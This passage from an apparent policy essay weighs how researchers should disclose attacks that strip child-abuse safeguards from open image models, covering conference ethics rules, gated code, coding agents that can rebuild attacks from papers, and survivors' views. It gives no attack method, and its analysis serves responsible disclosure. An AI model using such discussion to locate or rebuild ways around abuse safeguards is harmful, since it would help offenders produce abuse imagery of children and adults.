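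The last question is worth asking, but deciding not to release the code shouldn't usually mean withholding the paper, since the finding alone is of little use to an offender. When a model comes from a small group, Lent and colleagues suggest giving notice by opening an issue on the site where the model is shared. Such issues are often public, so a detailed one could amount to full disclosure. A short request for a private contact would be safer.

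Image researchers have much the same problem finding someone to tell, since they also often test open models that nobody actively maintains. The count of zero probably doesn't hold for image research in 2026, because both *Customization under Fire* and *When Scene Text Hijacks the Scene* report telling companies. But two papers are too few to establish a rate, and neither is about undoing a safeguard in an open model.

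The argument for releasing code carries over least well to image generators, because the person running one at home may be the offender. The defenders are mainly developers, hosts and academics, and a researcher can send code to most of them privately.

### What conferences require

Ethics rules are strictest in computer security. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) explains that conferences introduced them because publishing research can cause harm that authors may not be aware of, for instance by giving malicious people tools and methods. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity research is getting new ethics rules* reports that two major conferences, IEEE Security and Privacy and ACM CCS, have also stressed ethical review in their calls for papers.

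USENIX, an association that runs a leading security conference each August, has the most detailed rules. For the 2026 conference, it required every paper to include an appendix on ethics. Authors had to list everyone the research or its publication might affect, describe the possible harms and what they had done about them, and explain why they decided both to do the work and to publish it. For an attack on a safeguard against abuse, that list would have to include the children and adults in the pictures.

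Under the guidelines, approval from a university's ethics board isn't enough, because such boards may not understand security research. Authors also can't rely on precedent, so a team could not justify releasing attack code by pointing to similar papers that released theirs. Sometimes the most ethical choice under the guidelines is not to publish finished research.

Authors must also report a flaw to the responsible parties as soon as they discover it, or give convincing reasons for waiting. Reviewers may reject a paper if its authors told nobody before submitting it and can't justify the delay. If many organisations have to act, the guidelines suggest going through a coordinating body such as CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. This suits open image models because hosts and businesses need the report as well as the developer.

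None of this guarantees a clear answer about whether to publish. Lent and colleagues discuss a thought experiment about a flaw in a medical implant whose maker has gone out of business. Publishing the flaw respects patients' right to know what is in their bodies, while staying silent spares them fear about something they can't fix, and a respectable moral theory supports each choice. USENIX expects authors who face such a conflict to explain which principle they followed and why. Reviewers can then judge the reasoning, but two careful teams may still reach opposite decisions about the same attack.

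NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, asks for less. Authors fill in a checklist, and many reproduce it in their papers. According to the checklist guidelines reproduced in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026), reviewers can't reject a paper just because it lacks code, unless the code is central to its contribution.

A second item on the checklist, which *FlowErase-RL* reproduces, covers safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse, such as image generators. It lists usage guidelines, restrictions on access, and safety filters as options. Of these, only restricted access would do much to prevent misuse of an altered image model. The item does not mention attack code or prompts. According to the item, many papers need no such safeguards, and the rest should make their best effort to provide them.

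| | USENIX Security 2026 | USENIX Security 2027 | NeurIPS checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion of ethics | Compulsory appendix | Strongly encouraged | Question about safeguards for risky data and models |
| Code and other artefacts | Due with the paper | Due three days after the paper | Encouraged |
| Misuse as a reason to withhold | Yes, before defences are deployed | Yes, as "adversarial risk" | No special reason needed unless code is central |
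| Showing code only to reviewers | Unclear | Allowed | Has happened |

### When sharing conflicts with preventing harm

Security conferences want authors to share their artefacts because results that nobody can reproduce have little value. Under USENIX's *Ethics and open science policy*, authors who don't share theirs publicly and permanently face immediate rejection, even if reviewers have conditionally accepted the paper. A team that has undone a safeguard against abuse imagery could hardly follow this policy while minimising harm.

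USENIX's 2026 call for artefacts lets authors withhold material for ethical reasons, and gives interview transcripts and zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws that have no fix yet) as examples. Authors must still release everything else, and the organisers will reject an accepted paper if they don't find the reason satisfactory. The team in the example might withhold its attack code and altered weights but publish the software that scored the pictures, the results on harmless subjects and the code for any defence. Authors who are unsure can ask the organisers beforehand.

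The main 2026 rules allow authors to withhold an attack so that people can't use it "before defenses are deployed". *Customization under Fire* gives its reason for withholding in almost the same words. For 2027, USENIX has replaced the phrase with "adversarial risk", which sets no end point for withholding and is therefore easier to apply to downloaded weights.

The new rules also fix a problem with peer review. In 2026, acceptance depended on the continued public availability of any artefacts the authors had submitted. Read literally, this meant that a team could not show reviewers its attack code without also promising to publish it. The team could instead withhold the code from everyone and explain why, but reviewers then had to judge the attack without seeing it work. In 2027, authors can submit such code in confidence and state that it will not become public.

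Reviewers aren't supposed to know who wrote a paper, so authors must share code for confidential review through anonymous links that don't track visitors. If a link leaked, the authors would have no record of who had used it, and gated access normally depends on knowing who has received a file. Sharing altered weights is riskier still, because a reviewer in Britain may commit an offence by keeping them once the new law on generators is in force. The 2027 rules allow authors to cite legal constraints as a reason for not submitting an artefact, even to reviewers.

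In another respect the 2027 rules are weaker. The ethics appendix is now optional, while the open science appendix remains compulsory. A team must therefore give written reasons for withholding its attack code, but may not have to give any for publishing it. Reviewers will still consider ethics, and can ask for more information or reject a paper on ethical grounds. The organisers expect most papers to need little ethical analysis and want to save the effort for the risky ones. That is a fair aim, but it relies on somebody noticing that a paper is risky, and authors who haven't thought about misuse are the least likely to raise it.

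Conferences influence the timing of disclosure more than their rules suggest. In the first round for USENIX's 2026 conference, papers were due on 26 August 2025 and final versions on 15 January 2026. A team that warned a developer on the day it submitted, then waited for the conference to publish the paper, would have given at least 142 days' notice. USENIX also let authors ask for an embargo until the conference opened on 12 August 2026, nearly a year after submission.

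But the same rules let authors post a preprint, a version of the paper that has not been peer reviewed, at any time during review. Doing so removes the months of notice. Lent and colleagues point out that many papers on attacks appear as preprints and may never go through peer review. The code may have been public for months by the time a conference objects to its release.

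## Which release policy has the best case?

Conference rules require authors to give reasons for their release decisions but leave most of the choice to them. A team that has broken a safeguard could publish everything immediately, or warn the people affected first and publish later. It could also publish the finding and share the code only with vetted people, or publish the finding alone. A stricter policy would let only authorised bodies develop such attacks, so other teams would have nothing to release.

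Publishing the finding and restricting the code has the best case for a serious attack on a current open model. But AI coding agents, which write and run software with little supervision, make that policy weaker than it looks. The policy is also needlessly strict for attacks on defences that nobody uses.

### Publishing everything

Supporters of full disclosure, such as Schneier in 2007, would publish attacks at once. Their best argument about image generators is that secrecy lets developers advertise safeguards that fail. In its *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse*, Stability AI promises to release models only after training and evaluating them for child safety. Outsiders can't easily check such a promise. Thorn's *Safety by Design Three Month Progress Report* (2024) tracked similar commitments, but graded companies on their own accounts of their progress. If a team publishes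 a working attack, any rival, journalist or regulator can repeat the test.

This is a strong argument against hiding findings but a weaker one for releasing code. A credible finding is enough to contradict an advertisement, and researchers can often make a finding credible by testing on harmless subjects.

Lent and colleagues also make an argument about speed, citing a 2022 report by the security company Rapid7 that found attackers had used more than half of widely exploited vulnerabilities within a day of disclosure. A company protecting its servers may well need ready-made code to keep up, but when an offender runs an image generator at home, there is no defender to use that code.

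### Giving notice first

Lent and colleagues want researchers to warn those affected and then usually publish with code. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want something similar for jailbreaks. Lent and colleagues make a good case that a warning is useful even though nobody can patch downloaded weights. When researchers found abuse images in a large public training dataset, companies that had already used it couldn't repair their models by changing a few lines of code, but they needed the warning to decide whether to retrain or accept the risk.

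Giving notice is hard when many models are involved. Lent and colleagues point out that it depends on personal contact, while their field expects researchers to test more and more models. One general attack might work on dozens of base models and thousands of altered versions. A team could reasonably notify only the developers of the base models, the largest hosts and a coordinating body.

The bigger weakness is that a notice period delays publication without limiting what is published, so everyone gets the code after 90 days. Notice is worth adding to any of the other policies, but it isn't enough by itself when the attack is dangerous.

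### Restricting the code

*Customization under Fire* shares its code only with verified people, and Shevlane and Dafoe have suggested that scientists could share some tools among themselves. OpenAI has taken a similar approach with a defensive tool, a classifier it announced in November 2026 to help investigators sort abuse images and recognise AI-generated ones. According to gen-ai.news' *OpenAI wants to stop deepfakes from overwhelming child abuse tiplines* (2026), only vetted organisations will get it, free of charge. OpenAI (2026) also published a model card with sections on the tool's evaluation and known limitations, so the public can read about the classifier without having access to it.

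Hotlines and police units are easier to vet than people who ask for attack code. The hotlines and units are few and well known, while a person who asks for the code may be a doctoral student or somebody pretending to be one.

Gated files also leak. Suppose a team sends its code to 50 people, and each has a 1% chance of leaking it through malice or carelessness. The chance of at least one leak is $1-0.99^{50}$, or about 40%. With five recipients, it is about 5%. A leak is usually no worse than publishing the code on the first day, but offenders may get the file before defenders know it is out. The team should keep the list of recipients short and treat anything it shares with dozens of people as likely to become public.

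Another objection is that gates favour well-known institutions. Lent and colleagues note that most documents on AI governance come from the West, while most of the security papers they studied came from Asia. A gate run by a few British and American universities could shut out many of the people who do this research. Published criteria and a right of appeal would help, as would letting supervisors vouch for students without a reputation.

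A team could avoid much of this by keeping the attack code private and running it for other people. Someone with a new safeguard would send in the protected model, and the team would return the results. This works as well for an unknown student as for a famous laboratory. But it takes the team's time, and the applicant has to trust a possible competitor with unpublished work.

### What coding agents can rebuild

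Withholding code does little good if a coding agent can recreate it from the paper. Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested this on ordinary machine learning research in *RECLAIM*, asking agents to reproduce one main result from each of 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers. The best success rate was 41% for papers with released code, data and weights, and 15% for papers where agents had to write the code themselves. The team counted files behind a permission request as unavailable, so the lower figure is the relevant one for gated code.

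This suggests that withholding code still makes a real difference, though the test doesn't isolate the effect. The two figures come from different papers, and the papers without code may have been harder to reproduce for other reasons.

The 15% success rate could easily underestimate how often an attack could be rebuilt. Success meant matching the published number within a tolerance, whereas an offender needs only an attack that works. On papers that came with code but no weights, the two strongest agents got at least a partial result about two thirds of the time, even though no agent fully matched more than 27%. The agents' most common mistake was implementing the method without checking it against the paper's numbers, but someone rebuilding an attack on an image model would see at once whether it worked.

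Each agent also had only one try per paper, at an average cost of about $12. If every try had an independent 15% chance of success, at least one of 15 tries would succeed about 91% of the time, at a total cost of around $180. This may overstate the chance of success, because an agent may fail on some papers however often it tries. But Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of cost, and better agents would presumably succeed more often.

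Companies that run agents on their own servers can refuse requests to rebuild an attack, but this offers limited protection. Three of the four agents in the test, including the strongest, used open-weight models on the team's own machines, so no company could have seen or refused the requests.

A smaller study got a far more worrying result. Hans and Bilionis (2026), in *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, ran agents 12 times on four papers without letting them use the papers' original code. Every run finished, and the agents matched all 158 results they had set out to reproduce. The agents chose those results and the rules for judging a match themselves, so this is a more generous test. Three of the papers are well known and date from 2016 and 2017, so the agents may have seen similar code in training. But Hans and Bilionis also made the agents keep records and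 pass outside checks before finishing, which may explain some of the improvement. If so, people can get more out of existing agents without waiting for new ones.

Coding agents also make released code more dangerous. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) tested two agents on 221 tasks from 54 papers and found that they could reliably reproduce results when they had the original code and data. The tasks were easier than usual because they covered only results that people had already reproduced by hand. Even so, a person who once needed some skill to run published attack code may now need only an agent. This brings code closer to altered weights in ease of use.

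Researchers can use the same ability to check one another. In 2026, Hugging Face and AlphaXiv organised an effort to reproduce papers from ICML, another machine learning conference. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* explains that they did so because many AI papers come without code. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports that 1,221 participants with coding agents examined 2,226 papers in 19 days, fully reproduced 266, and found at least one false or contested claim in 23%. A second team could also rebuild an attack in private to confirm that it works. That team would need a full description of the attack, which the original researchers could provide without publishing it.

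Describing a method now differs less from releasing its code, and the choice between publishing a full description and publishing only the finding matters more. Before publishing, a team can give its draft to an AI agent on its own machines and ask it to carry out the attack on a harmless subject. If the agent succeeds, the team should treat the description as code. If it fails, the draft is safer, but only against that agent and perhaps only for a few months.

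### Publishing only the finding

Culp came close to this policy in 2001, as did the child-safety organisations that advised FLARE-AI's developers. Coding agents have strengthened the case for it, because they can't rebuild much from a sentence reporting that a safeguard failed. That sentence is still enough to warn a business or lawmaker not to rely on the safeguard, which is most of the public benefit.

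But a finding without code is harder to check, and a developer can dismiss it. The developer could test the finding by asking the team to restore a harmless subject. If the developer refuses, a hotline with permission to test or a second research team could confirm the result.

Withholding the details of an attack mainly hinders people who build safeguards, because they need those details to test new defences properly. A team can instead share the details with them privately, which is a form of gated access that restricts the description as well as the code. For the most dangerous attacks, this is better than either withholding the details from everyone or publishing the description and restricting only the code.

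### Leaving attacks to authorised bodies

If nobody develops an attack, it can't leak, and there is no paper from which an agent could rebuild it. Authorised testers could also get better evidence than anyone working with cartoon creatures.

Britain's planned testing scheme comes closest to this policy. In *AI-generated child sexual abuse* (2026), the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) calls for compulsory testing before release to ensure that nobody can adapt a model to generate CSAM. In *Harm without limits*, it also offers to work with academics and to audit models independently before and after launch. The IWF doesn't ask for a ban on outside research, and neither does anyone else discussed here.

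A ban would depend on the authorised bodies doing the work and reporting the results. British law doesn't require companies to carry out safety tests before release or to share them, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. Mithani's *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) describes the Stanford proposal for a safe harbour in the United States as a protection for technology companies. If companies alone could study attacks, the public would mostly learn about failures from the companies whose products had failed.

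The independent academics who exposed weaknesses in concept removal worked mostly on lawful subjects such as art styles. Stopping that work would have made developers more confident in their safeguards without improving them. The fifth policy is right for tests that require illegal images but too broad for other tests. The case for it would be stronger if testing were compulsory and testers had to publish whether each model passed.

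### Whether survivors should have a say

Under all these policies except the last, the research team makes the decision, sometimes with reviewers, and the people in the pictures have no part in it.

Survivors have been excluded before. In *Survivor Perspectives on Institutional Use of Child Sexual Abuse Material*, Ballin, Humphries and colleagues (2025) reviewed how police, courts, companies and academics use real abuse images, and found that those who set the rules rarely included the people depicted. The literature had almost nothing on the views of survivors as a distinct group until 2017, when the Canadian Centre for Child Protection surveyed 150 of them. That work led to the formation of a survivors' group called the Phoenix 11.

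In *We Are Those Children*, the survivors' group Phoenix 11 responded to a group of academics who had criticised a proposed EU law on detecting abuse images. The survivors objected that the academics didn't appear to have consulted anyone like them, and rejected the idea that a law isn't worth passing because criminals will adapt to it. The dispute was about scanning for images, but researchers make a similar argument when they justify publishing an attack by saying that offenders will find a way anyway. That may be true of a particular attack, but survivors can reasonably expect evidence for it.

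The group is just as sceptical of companies. In *Don't Leave CSAM Victims Behind in Legislative Efforts*, the Phoenix 11 complain that large technology companies endorsed voluntary child-safety principles and then failed children. That is a good reason to have outsiders test developers' claims and publish the failures. Neither statement mentions attacks on image models, so it would be wrong to count the Phoenix 11 as supporters of any of the five policies.

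The Irish Examiner article *'It should be illegal,' says survivor of child sexual abuse* reports that Ireland's specialist service for survivors has called for a "total ban" on AI that can produce sexual abuse imagery of children and adults. Taken literally, such a ban would cover many ordinary open image models as well as altered ones.

Survivors also differ about how involved they want to be. Monash University's *Handle with care* draws on interviews with 13 survivors and 11 professionals, plus 87 anonymous survey responses. Some survivors wanted institutions to tell them about uses of abuse material, and others did not. In a joint statement, participants wrote that for many of them, even lawful use can feel like a continuation of the original harm. The study recommends notifying survivors who opt in and finding better ways to seek consent.

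That study is about real images, and a team that experiments on cartoon creatures isn't using anyone's. But altered models can be made from real images. IWF has found adapters trained on the abuse images of a woman now in her twenties, whom it calls Olivia. Researchers who shared such a file, even under careful access controls, would be using her images again.

There are fair objections to giving survivors a say. A small panel can't speak for everyone, the work could be distressing, and most members wouldn't be able to judge whether an attack is new. These are mainly reasons not to ask survivors to vote on every paper. Whether an attack makes abuse easier is largely a technical question, but computer scientists have no special authority on how much extra risk to children is acceptable in return for knowledge.

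The University of Bristol's *Virtual abuse, infinite harm* describes a 2024 project on online abuse in which an advisory panel of people with lived experience commented on the methods and attended strategic meetings. A conference or disclosure clearinghouse could pay a similar panel to help write its rules and review any plan to release something dangerous permanently, while keeping members away from abusive images. The panel should also include adults targeted by sexual deepfakes.

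The panel shouldn't be able to veto a bare finding that a safeguard is broken, because other potential victims have an interest in knowing. A child-protection body shouldn't stand in for survivors either. The IWF knows much more than most researchers about what offenders can already do, but its members include AI developers, and its interests aren't identical to those of the people in the images.

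### Five questions, in order

A team can turn these arguments into a sequence of questions. It should answer them separately for each artefact, because the answers for a sentence and a set of weights usually differ.

1. Is it lawful to make, keep and share this? A team has to ask before the experiment, since it may commit an offence without publishing anything. If the answer is no, the team stops here.
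2. What does it add for offenders? The comparison is with the easiest method already available for images of the same quality, and it should assume that offenders have a good coding agent.
3. Who can act on it, and do they need this artefact to do so? If only a few people need it, the team can send it to them. If nobody does, there is no reason to release it.
4. Can others check the claim another way? If they can, the need for proof no longer justifies releasing the attack.
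5. Can the team undo the release? It can stop running tests for other people at any time, but it can't recall a public file.

The last question matters because waiting leaves both choices open. Suppose there is a probability $q$ that a release will do net harm $L$, and otherwise it will do good worth $B$. Waiting would reveal which, but would lose a fraction $\delta$ of the good. Waiting is then better whenever

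$$qL>(1-q)\,\delta B.$$

With invented values of $q=0.1$ and $\delta=0.2$, the team should wait if the possible harm is more than 1.8 times the possible good. If it could only publish now or never, withholding would be justified only if the possible harm were more than nine times the possible good. The lower threshold for waiting applies only if the team expects to learn something, such as an authorised tester's result or whether a rival model without the safeguard is about to appear.

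### A published defence that fails

Suppose a university group publishes a concept-removal method and claims that retraining can't undo it. No popular model uses the method. A second team uses it to remove a cartoon character, then brings the character back with ordinary retraining.

The finding and the description are lawful and add almost nothing for offenders, who already know about retraining and have no protected model to use it on. Developers considering the defence can act on the finding. The team should tell the group that built the defence, give it a few weeks to point out mistakes, and then publish both the finding and the description.

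Whether to release the code is nearly as easy to decide. It does nothing new, and other academics can use it to test the next defence, so the team can publish it with the cartoon example. The prompts are harmless, and altered weights that restore only the cartoon character would do little harm, but few people need the weights once they have the code.

If a large developer were about to release a model with this defence, however, the team should warn the developer before publishing the attack, while it can still postpone the release.

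### A cheap general attack on a widely used model

Now suppose a developer releases a much better open image model whose safeguard has resisted every known attack. A team finds a method that defeats it in an hour on a home computer, and expects the method to work on similar models. No comparable model without the safeguard is in circulation. The team has worked only with harmless subjects.

The team should publish the finding, because businesses and lawmakers are relying on the safeguard. Publishing even this much carries some risk, since offenders learn that an attack exists and may look for it. The team can reduce the risk by giving hosts and businesses time to prepare and by not saying what kind of attack it is. The developer can confirm the result with a challenge test.

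The hardest decision is whether to publish the full description of the attack. It would help academics, but it could also lead some people to make images the safeguards are meant to block, even though they wouldn't have done so with an older model. If an agent can rebuild the attack from the draft, the public version should contain little more than the finding. The rest should go to the developer, who can change the next model; the main hosts, who can look for files that use the method; and an authorised tester, who can confirm the danger.

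The team should either keep the code and run it for others, or share it with a handful of people. It should not release prompts that defeat the safeguard. It should also review these decisions regularly, perhaps once a year. If an equally good model without the safeguard has become common, the attack adds much less to what people can already do, and the team can publish the description.

### A set of altered weights

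In the last case, a team has removed a popular model's safeguard against sexual content and wants to release the altered weights so that others can check its scores.

The scores are safe to publish if they don't reveal an easy target that offenders had overlooked. The description and code raise the same questions as in the previous case, and the team can be fairly open about both if the model is old and the method is familiar.

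Even then, the team should not release the weights. Using them takes no skill, and the release would be permanent. The developer can make its own, and others can check the scores by a challenge test or by having a second team repeat the work. A builder of detection software might want the file as an example, but an authorised body could hold it for that purpose if the law allows. The team should measure what it needs to and then delete the weights. In Britain, merely keeping them may become a crime once the offence on CSAM generators is in force.

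### Where the policies part

The table shows what each policy would lead to if a team applied it strictly.

| Policy | Failed academic defence | Cheap attack on a widely used model | Altered weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish everything | Everything at once | Everything at once | Public, if lawful |
| Notify, then publish | Everything, after telling the defence's authors | Everything, after a notice period | Public after notice, if lawful |
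| Publish the finding, gate the code | Finding and method public, code on request | Finding and method public, code for a few people | Vetted people only, if lawful |
| Publish only the finding | Finding | Finding | Finding |
| Leave attacks to authorised bodies | Only authorised testers do the work | Only authorised testers do the work | Only authorised testers hold them |

The first four policies all make the finding public and differ only on whether to warn anyone first. None of them provides a good reason to publicly post weights altered to remove the safeguard. Lent and colleagues favour releasing code except where it would be inappropriate, and posting these weights is surely such a case.

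Notice followed by publication is the best policy for the failed academic defence. The last three policies are too restrictive because they would slow honest checking to keep a familiar technique from people who already have it.

The serious disagreement is over whether to publish the description and code of an attack that takes few resources and works on a strong safeguard. Publishing them would help many academics a little, but it could also give many offenders an attack they don't already have. The team should publish the finding and restrict the description and code, even though a capable agent may eventually work out the method without them.
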